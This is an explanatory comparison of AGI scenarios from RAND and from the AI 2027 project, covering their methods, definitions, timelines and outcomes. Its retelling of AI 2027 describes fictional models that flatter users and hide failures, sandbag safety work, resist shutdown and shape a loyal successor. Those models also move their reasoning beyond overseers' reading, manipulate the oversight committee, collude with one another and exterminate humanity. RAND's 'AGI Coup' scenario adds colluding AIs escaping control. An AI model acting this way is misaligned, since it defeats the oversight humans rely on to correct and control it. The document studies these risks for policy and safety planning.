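# National-security and AI-safety scenarios of artificial general intelligence compared

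## The two groups, their scenarios and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. In the 2020s two groups began to publish detailed accounts of how it might arrive and what might follow: analysts at defence and foreign-policy think tanks, and forecasters who worry mainly about the safety of the technology itself. The two groups tend to build their accounts around different events. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the decisive event is an American AI company's model deceiving its developers. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, sketches eight futures. Five of them centre on a shift of power between the United States and China, or a conflict over one, and AI systems take over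 in only one of the eight.

### Who writes the scenarios, and for whom

Defence and foreign-policy analysts at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) write national-security scenarios, mainly for governments. RAND is a nonprofit that has advised the US government since the early Cold War, and CNAS is a Washington think tank. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe an initiative that RAND launched in December 2023, which brings together technologists, strategists, economists and philosophers to consider how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Mitre and Predd leave open when or whether that will happen, but they treat AI that equals or exceeds human abilities as a credible possibility, because a government that assumed the opposite would have no ideas ready if it arrived. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations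 for company leaders, academics and foreign partners as well as policymakers.

AI-safety scenarios come from people who worry mainly that advanced AI may escape human control, or that someone may use it to seize power. The best-known producer is the AI Futures Project, a small group Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. His co-authors on *AI 2027* include Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, a former AI-safety researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. They published the scenario on an open website and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) hoped that readers would come to find a timeline of three to five years plausible, or at least say specifically why they did not.

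The groups overlap in people, citations and funders, so "two groups" here means two tendencies rather than separate camps. Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published. Each side's main scenario text cites the other side's work. RAND funds its AGI centre partly with philanthropic gifts, on which AI-safety groups also depend.

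### Scenario writing at RAND

RAND's habit of writing scenarios comes from planning for nuclear war. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces it to Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who distrusted the computer models around him. In a 1957 survey, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. "Statistical uncertainty" concerns random fluctuation, and analysts can calculate it. "Real uncertainty" remains however much they compute, because people start from different assumptions and want different things. They may disagree, for example, about how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth.

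Kahn dealt with real uncertainty by writing scenarios, plausible stories that had to show how a hypothetical situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. He and his colleagues wrote these stories in batches to supply settings for future weapons and wars that game theory and probabilistic forecasts had not covered. They did not offer them as predictions.

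Kahn left RAND in 1961 and took scenarios to business through his own institute, while RAND kept writing nuclear ones. In *How Nuclear War Might Start*, Digby, Millot and Schwabe (1988) sketched a range of wars for the early twenty-first century. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) instead told teams of players that someone had already used a nuclear weapon and asked them what US policy should now be. RAND later reused this format for attacks on information systems, as *Strategic Information Warfare* describes, and its AGI games still carry the name "Day After".

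RAND already had experience with both written scenarios and crisis games when it turned to AGI. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), published in November 2023, a month before the initiative began, contains four short scenarios that differ in who controls AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium. The eight futures of 2025 also draw on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique from the early 1990s in which a planner lists a plan's assumptions, then looks for signposts that would show one of them failing. Pavel and colleagues chose their futures for the size of the consequences rather than their likelihood, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves some planning.

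### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

The other line of scenarios has a much shorter history. On 6 August 2021, Kokotajlo (2021) published *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario covering the following five years. He wrote it for a workshop on such vignettes while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He first wrote an account of 2022, then took it as given when writing 2023, and continued in this way to 2026.

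Kokotajlo wrote his scenario forwards, year by year, partly because real events run that way, whereas most writers begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it. Another reason was that researchers on AI risk argued mostly in abstractions, such as whether one power or several would dominate, and hardly anyone had described what the world would look like in a given year. Buck Shlegeris, another AI-safety researcher, had asked for such a description, with a figure for world GDP every year, but admitted that he could not write one unless AI progress was ridiculously fast. Kokotajlo also found it hard, and concedes in *What 2026 looks like* that he made a good deal up and at several points kept a step he thought implausible because he could think of nothing better.

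The promised continuation did not appear for almost four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay, which, by Alexander's account, limited what he could say in public. The AI Futures Project was formed to write the sequel. For *AI 2027*, the team again worked forward, writing one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing a first ending, in which the race to build stronger AI continues, they added a more hopeful branch in which the race slows.

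Kokotajlo's method fits Kahn's demand for a step-by-step account fairly well, and the AI 2027 team compares its exercise to US military war games about a conflict over Taiwan. But Kahn wanted many scenarios side by side and said he was not predicting the future, while Kokotajlo wrote the single course of events he found most plausible and wanted to know afterwards how close he had come.

### AGI and its competing definitions

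There is no generally accepted definition of AGI, even within RAND. Pavel and colleagues use the term for AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can, though they add in a footnote that defining it is not their purpose. RAND Europe (2025) defines AGI more broadly, as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. An AI that could do nearly all office work but could not write a decent novel would therefore meet RAND Europe's definition but not that of Pavel and colleagues.

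Companies' definitions differ in similar ways. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's charter, which uses "economically valuable work" as the standard, with Google DeepMind's definition, which refers to most cognitive tasks, and describes such definitions as political instruments. Researchers have tried to replace the wording with measurement. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard and adapt psychologists' tests of human ability to ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory especially weak. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either.

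This dispute was about a distant event until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he too thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Even when a test is named, people can disagree about what the results show. On ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

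A government's response to AGI can depend on how it defines AGI. In the RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had, which in turn depended on what each player took AGI to be. Players who expected a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in power for whoever builds AGI first, wanted aggressive action that would bypass normal government procedure.

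One way around the problem is to stop waiting for AI to cross an AGI threshold. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two members of Congress and experts from RAND and elsewhere, who broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI systems gain particular abilities, whether or not people agree to call the result AGI. That seems right for policy, but it makes scenarios harder to compare, because two authors who both write "AGI in 2030" may mean different systems.

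### What comes after AGI, and what can go wrong

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and an intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI systems. RAND's researchers use "takeoff" more loosely, for the arrival of AGI and the upheaval around it. AI 2027 measures the feedback with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. Adoption, which economists call diffusion, is the separate process in which firms, armies and agencies put a technology to use, and it may lag well behind the research.

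Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay describes a mild case. Developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged and measure engagement by conversation length, so the chatbot learns to stall. The developers notice and change the measure. AI 2027 warns of a case that nobody notices. A company can specify that its model must be honest and train it accordingly, but it cannot reliably check whether the model has become honest or has only learned to be honest about what its examiners can verify.

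Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or shut down AI systems. The stalling chatbot is misaligned, but its makers still control it. Loss of control can also happen without a revolt. Pavel and colleagues observe that people might voluntarily hand over authority because AI runs things more efficiently, and so create an opening for misaligned systems.

### Scenario and forecast

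A scenario describes a course of events that its author wants readers to think through, whether or not the author expects it to happen. A forecast states what will probably happen, with a date or a probability, so that someone can score it later. Each step added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he regards stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. He said that writing out every step sometimes shows that an idea he had dismissed makes sense, or that one he believed has plot holes.

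RAND's eight futures form a scenario set (several alternative futures in one publication). The report gives them no probabilities and states that they are not predictions. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only its authors' modal year for AGI, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. *AI 2027* is therefore a scenario that contains some forecasts, and a reader can fairly hold its authors to those forecasts without expecting every scene to come true.

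### Five questions for every scenario

Five questions bring out where the scenarios differ.

1. When does AGI come? A date means little until the author says which event it marks, and some scenarios, including RAND's eight, have no dates at all.
2. How fast do things change afterwards? Research inside the AI companies and adoption outside them can run at very different speeds in the same story. In *AI 2027* the US Defense Department signs more AI contracts in late 2026, while its own procurement process slows the technology's use.
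3. Who or what is the main threat? It may be a rival state, a misaligned AI, a terrorist group or a handful of people who use AI to take power. Most authors mention several of these, so the thing to look for is which one drives the plot.
4. Do AI systems act for themselves? In some scenarios every important decision belongs to a government or a company, and AI only makes its owner stronger. In others the AI has aims of its own. National-security authors have not ignored that possibility: Pavel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI could become "an actor, not just a factor".
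5. What is a good ending? An American lead over China is one answer, and continued human control over AI is another. A scenario can deliver either without the other. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to join the two concerns: they want humans to keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and argue that nobody can build the conditions for this unless relations between the competing powers are stable enough.

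## AI 2027: one company's race to superintelligence, month by month

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by about six months in mid-2026. OpenBrain's models, named Agent-0 to Agent-5, are at least as important to the story as the humans, because each one helps build the next. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which everybody dies and one in which they don't.

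### OpenBrain automates its own research

In late 2025 OpenBrain is building data centres large enough to train a model with 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. It concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because the more of its research it can automate, the faster it can extend its lead over competitors. By early 2026 its new model, Agent-1, has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-defined coding problems very quickly, but it is bad at long tasks, such as finishing a video game it has not played before. It works best when closely managed.

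In mid-2026, export controls have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so its leaders start merging the country's AI research into a collective under DeepCent and build it a guarded data-centre zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence services think they can steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the learned numbers that make it up, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leaders decide to wait for a better model rather than steal Agent-1 now.

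Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the pace of algorithmic research. The safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but the tests don't show whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. A few dozen US officials know what it can do, as do the Chinese spies who have worked inside the company for years. In February, China steals the model in less than two hours, using an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy around 4 per cent of the file from each. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which achieve little because China has cut the zone off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

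Two breakthroughs in March produce Agent-3. The first lets the model pass its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, instead of writing out its reasoning in English that humans can read, as earlier models did. AI 2027 calls these lists "neuralese" and estimates that they can carry perhaps a thousand times more information. The second is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets a model use a lot of computation on a problem, trains a new version to reach the same answer with less, and repeats. Agent-3 can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, faster and at lower cost. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Research still goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because coding is only one of the things that limit it.

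By June, AIs have made OpenBrain's research ten times as fast as it would be without them. The remaining human researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, made mostly by the AIs. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public and announces that it has achieved AGI.

### Agent-4 and the leaked memo

OpenBrain does not intend to build a deceptive model, but its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training aims at honesty, and it works only where graders can check the answer. Agent-3 therefore flatters its users and covers up its failures, though it is not plotting anything. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is plotting to pursue its own goals: continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It cares about humanity's preferences roughly as much as most people care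 about insects' preferences.

Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies run at 50 times human speed and give OpenBrain a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 if it keeps looking trustworthy. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written rules. It also deliberately does poor work on the small share of safety research that might expose it.

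The safety team finds inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is working against it. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as though Agent-4 had been sabotaging that work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also indicate that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. The team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

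In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House has begun to worry about OpenBrain's power as well as its AI, and it puts government officials and company executives on a joint Oversight Committee. The committee hears arguments for and against stopping all use of Agent-4, then votes six to four. *AI 2027* has an ending for each result, and two members changing sides would reverse the vote.

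This is the most persuasive part of the scenario because no one has to act maliciously for it to happen. The evidence is inconclusive, and the downside of acting on it is obvious. But this part depends heavily on neuralese. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, humans will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

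### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously than before. By November 2027 it has built Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is soon better at office politics than anyone at OpenBrain, and it makes sure that the committee sees evidence in favour of giving it more autonomy. AI 2027 argues that this would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many of the people it has to convince already believe that it is safe.

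China is now three months behind and desperate for a mutual slowdown. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened the General Secretary with their own case that the AIs are misaligned, and he offers unprecedented concessions. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. By December, Cabinet officials and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control.

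OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028 and the economy booms. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, is misaligned too. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories without the usual regulations, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race, on terms the AIs proposed. Both replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. They believe its goal is for both nations to flourish, but it serves the two AIs that designed it.

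For a while people live very comfortably, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. Then the robot economy runs out of space. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Chinese and Americans both die, and no human institution is left to hold power. By 2035 laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and bioengineered human-like creatures sit in office-like surroundings, reading progress reports and approving of the progress.

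### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of AI 2027, the vote goes the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been coordinating. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who ask isolated copies the same questions about past work and get contradictory answers. From these lies, the researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks, and had hidden the method so that it could shape its successor with it. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down on this evidence.

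Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English again. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but its plots fail because humans can read its reasoning. The researchers try one training method after another on it and read its thoughts to see which of the company's rules it has actually adopted. Safer-2, in January 2028, is both aligned and readable. It can check the more advanced Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, by April. Nobody can fully confirm that Safer-4 is aligned, since AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety argument. AI 2027 assumes that it is, and acknowledges that this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

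Meanwhile a small group acquires enormous power. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. A few members fantasise about using the AI to take over the world. A rule that every member can read the others' conversations with the AI helps restrain them.

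DeepCent catches up while OpenBrain is retraining, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power and soon regains the lead. In July 2028 the misaligned DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to betray China in return for resources in space. The two AIs draft a public peace treaty to be enforced by a new AI, Consensus-1, which also secretly enforces their real deal. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the cover story. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China, AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other countries join a world government with United Nations branding and obvious American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

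*AI 2027* leaves open who rules after that. The committee controls the AIs but has allowed a mostly fair presidential election in 2028, which the Vice President wins. *AI 2027* argues that this arrangement cannot last, because the committee must eventually either hand its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to end democracy, and it treats both outcomes as plausible. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario is blunter. It calls the same events a "committee takeover" and is thankful only that the committee's members mostly use their power well.

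### What Washington and Beijing decide

The US government spends most of 2027 reacting. After seeing Agent-2 in February, the administration moves AI from fifth to second on its list of priorities. A staffer drafts options up to full nationalisation, but the President defers to advisers from the technology industry and settles for stricter security requirements. In May the government demands clearances for everyone who works on the models. Some foreigners lose their posts, as do some employees who sympathise with the AI-safety cause and might leak. By August the government is wiretapping staff and has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, and its planning leads to an emergency shutdown system.

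The Defense Department wants Agent-2 for cyberwarfare, and in both endings it acquires robots and drones designed by AI. It never carries out its planned attack on China's data centres, and the United States and China never go to war.

The US government makes its largest decisions late in the scenario. Its officials sit on the committee that votes on Agent-4. In the race ending, the President turns down China's offer of a pause. In the slowdown ending, he picks "We win, they lose" from a list of strategies Safer-3 has drawn up. By the summer of 2028, AIs are steering the negotiations on both sides.

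Beijing decides to centralise its research and steal Agent-2. After that it mostly seeks treaties, without success. American diplomats dismiss its overtures in August 2027, and in the slowdown ending, the December talks fail because neither side trusts the other or wants to be seen giving in. China's actions affect the plot less than its position in the race does. Whenever somebody at OpenBrain or in the White House proposes stopping, somebody else points out that DeepCent is a few months behind. If DeepCent were two years behind, the committee would have little reason to keep Agent-4 running.

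### How the authors built it, and how sure they were

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is much harder to extrapolate. The team thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

The war games supplied ideas for how governments and companies might behave. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for eight to fourteen people. Past players include researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027, when the US has a superhuman coder whose weights have already been stolen, because that is the last point in the story that the team considers anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence.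 All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war, so the peaceful course of both written endings is only one of the outcomes players reached. Reviewers of the drafts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who worries about its risks, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current methods.

Five research supplements support the text, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security (AI Futures Project, *Research*). *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses public information about chip production and spending to project that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and that each of the two or three largest developers will use 15 to 20 per cent of it. Its estimates of how the leading company would divide its computing power in 2027 assume the scenario's rapid progress,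 so they show that the story is consistent but are not evidence for it.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. One of their methods extends a trend that the evaluation group METR found in the length of tasks AI can complete. The other starts from the date when AI should top out on a benchmark of AI-research tasks, then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and vague instructions. The median forecasts, which also allow for factors outside both models, were 2028 from Jurkovic, 2030 from Lifland, and 2033 from three professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch. In the story, the coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of these medians.

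In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) simply assume the March 2027 date and ask how long the rest would take.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Authors' median | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
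| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The story therefore stays near the middle of the takeoff forecast until the last step, where the range is so wide that the median is not very informative. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer to both forecasts, saying that the forecasts rely substantially on intuitive judgement.

The goals supplement covers what the AIs might end up wanting. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the team had given the particular goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, and said that any specific guess about the AIs' goals is unlikely to be correct. The security supplement argues that the theft of Agent-2 is plausible because no American developer was on course to keep out a determined state by 2027.

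The team has since moved its dates back, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the real pace of events at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. The team has also reconsidered OpenBrain's dominance, and in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind.

### AI 2027 on the five questions

OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI. By the stricter standard of matching humans at roughly any intellectual task, AGI arrives somewhat later, because that summer the best human researchers are still better than Agent-3 at choosing which experiments to run. Superintelligence follows in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending.

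Change is fastest inside OpenBrain, where research in August 2027 runs 25 times as fast as it would without AI, compared with 10 times at DeepCent. The public sees only older or weaker models, though 10 per cent of Americans consider an AI a close friend by July. Adoption is slow in 2026 but causes little delay once superintelligent systems manage it. AI 2027 has the robot economy doubling in about a year or less, and overall economic growth accelerating roughly thirtyfold within a few years.

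Misaligned AI is the main threat in both endings, and even the Chinese government falls because its own AI betrays it. The second danger is a handful of Americans controlling an obedient superintelligence. The American characters most fear a Chinese victory, which happens in neither ending.

In AI 2027, AI systems have more agency than any government. They pursue their own aims, choose their successors' goals and divide up outer space between them. The authors are least confident about this part, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

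AI 2027 prefers the slowdown to its other ending but does not recommend it. The slowdown is its authors' best guess at how people might muddle through, with luck, a great deal of technical work and decent people winning the power struggles. They endorse the vote to slow down but reject many of the other choices in both branches. They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and they asked the companies to write ten pages describing what success would look like instead.

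## RAND's eight futures for world power after AGI

*AI 2027* tells one story with two endings. In July 2025, three months after it appeared, Pavel and colleagues at RAND published eight futures without dated timelines or named characters. Each is described in less than a page, followed by a discussion of the assumptions that would have to hold for it to come true. Pavel and colleagues want policymakers to judge those assumptions for themselves.

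### One developer or many, and four outcomes

The eight futures form a grid. The rows separate worlds where one actor leads AGI development from worlds where several actors race closely. The columns are four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development halts.

| Future | Developers | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | US gains | Several countries build AGI, but the US and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips |
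| 2. Cold War 2 | Several | Adversaries gain | The US and China build roughly equal AGI, and the US loses its clear economic and military edge |
| 3. The Wild Frontier | Several | Both lose | AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and radicals, more than governments can handle at once |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | Several | Development halts | An AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, and both the US and China cheat |
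| 5. The New '90s | One | US gains | The US government and American companies build AGI together, and rivals fall years behind |
| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | One | Adversaries gain | AGI suits centralised rule, and China's influence grows while unemployment and disinformation weaken the US |
| 7. The AGI Coup | One | Both lose | AGIs cooperate with each other and escape human control |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Development halts | China fears falling behind for good and turns to military threats |

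Gains and losses are relative to a country's position before AGI, so Cold War 2 counts as a gain for America's adversaries even though China only catches up with the United States. Pavel and colleagues also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries gain equally at everyone else's expense. They included it in the first two columns because such gains usually favour one side.

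Some of the stories only loosely fit their cells. In The Corked Bottle, development is supposed to halt, but both powers keep funding it in secret and it only slows. The AGI Coup is in the one-developer row, although "a few well-resourced companies" build the AGIs.

Pavel and colleagues chose the number of developers as an axis partly because the US government can influence it. Export controls on chips, for example, affect how many places have enough computing power to train an advanced model. This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when Pavel and colleagues argued that AI lacks the chokepoints that make nuclear weapons controllable and that hardware controls would not be enough.

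Experts disagree sharply about which row is more realistic. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations survey of more than 350 people published in July 2026, found that 46 per cent expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to remain concentrated in 2035, while 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 per cent gave an answer near the middle of the scale. This split is a good reason to write separate scenarios for the two cases instead of one for the average. But the survey defined concentration as two or three capable developers, so its concentrated world would include Cold War 2, which RAND puts in the other row.

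### The New '90s

The New '90s is named after the decade following the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival. American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. AI turns out to favour attackers because it is much better at finding software security flaws than at fixing them. The government therefore takes direct control of AI development and decides not to let the technology spread widely.

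Other countries create AGI more than a year after the United States and put it to use years later. Pavel and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as export controls that limit China's computing power or security that stops foreign spies from stealing American models. American AGI speeds up research in fields such as biology and materials science. The US economy grows, the military gets stronger, and the US government decides who else may use the most advanced systems.

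The New '90s can happen only if someone solves misalignment, the US government keeps its legitimacy through the upheaval, its adversaries become too weak to challenge it, and the United States relies far less on other countries than it did in 2025. The last condition looks especially doubtful, because Pavel and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the report that the United States does not control the semiconductor supply chain alone and needs its allies' help to keep chips from its rivals. They also concede that the historical analogies they offer for this future, the 1990s and Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution, are weak.

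### The AGI Coup

In the AGI Coup scenario, companies first race to build AGI and deploy it in valuable work such as chip design and software engineering. They also use it for AI research, and capabilities grow rapidly until the systems are clearly superhuman. Armed forces come to rely on AGI for critical tasks, and anyone who moves cautiously falls behind.

The companies have developed their systems too quickly for the safeguards to work. The AGIs coordinate with one another and pursue their own goals, while people hand them more and more decisions. Soon society depends on them so heavily that even people who notice the misbehaviour cannot switch them off. An AGI-controlled coalition becomes the world's dominant power and sets much of global policy for its own benefit.

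Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions behind this story:

1. Capable AI systems can come to pursue goals that conflict with humanity's interests. Experiments have shown AI systems learning goals that nobody intended, and some theoretical work suggests that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power.
2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail. People tend to defer to automated judgements, especially when they have to decide quickly or cannot easily check the answer. Some developers plan to use AI systems to design and oversee more advanced ones, and errors could compound from one generation to the next.
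3. AGIs can and will collude. Early research suggests that language models might be able to do this, but the story needs collusion on a much larger scale than anyone has demonstrated. For a more detailed example, a footnote refers readers to *AI 2027*.
4. AGIs that work together can overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues find this difficult to assess, because it depends on how capable the systems are and how well states defend the things they cannot afford to lose.

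Pavel and colleagues compare a takeover by military AIs to an ordinary military coup, but they think models of how humans seize power are of limited use for AGI. They aim only to raise the possibility, and do not try to say how an AGI coup would happen.

This choice is reasonable for some purposes. An official planning how a government could function without its AI systems doesn't need to know exactly how they turned against it. But someone trying to prevent the coup needs warning signs, which are hard to identify without some idea of the steps involved. For prevention, the four assumptions are more useful than the story because researchers can test at least the first three on existing systems.

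### Mushroom Cloud Computing

In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees the United States' growing lead in AI as a military threat. American export controls also deny China the chips it needs to benefit from AI economically. China's leaders fear economic strangulation, weaker control over their own country and a permanent loss of power. They conclude that they must act before the American lead becomes irreversible, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan by force.

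Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to Japan's in 1941, when the Japanese government faced US sanctions and preferred war to decline. They also cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities, as cases in which states took large risks to keep a rival from acquiring a powerful technology. They admit that China, unlike pre-war Japan, has nuclear weapons and an economy deeply tied to everyone else's, both of which might restrain it. But the danger would be real even if China's leaders were wrong about AGI, as long as they believed it conferred a lasting first-mover advantage.

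The description stops before any fighting begins. The grid's outcome, in which AI development halts, assumes that seizing or destroying a few key sites, such as Taiwan's chip factories, would be enough to stop a rival's programme. Pavel and colleagues say this may be false. The Council on Foreign Relations survey also gives reason for doubt, since 53 per cent of its respondents thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI capabilities further, perhaps because both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely.

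The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing start from nearly the same position, with the United States ahead and China short of chips. China's reaction is the main difference between America's best outcome and a possible nuclear war. A policy of getting as far ahead as possible therefore makes both more likely, which RAND's grid tends to hide by putting them in different columns. Because of this danger, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI. They do not offer their strategy as a way to win the race.

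### Assumption-based planning without a plan

The lists of assumptions come from assumption-based planning, a method Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed for US Army planners who were looking up to thirty years ahead (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). The Army had been extrapolating current trends, which works badly in very uncertain times.

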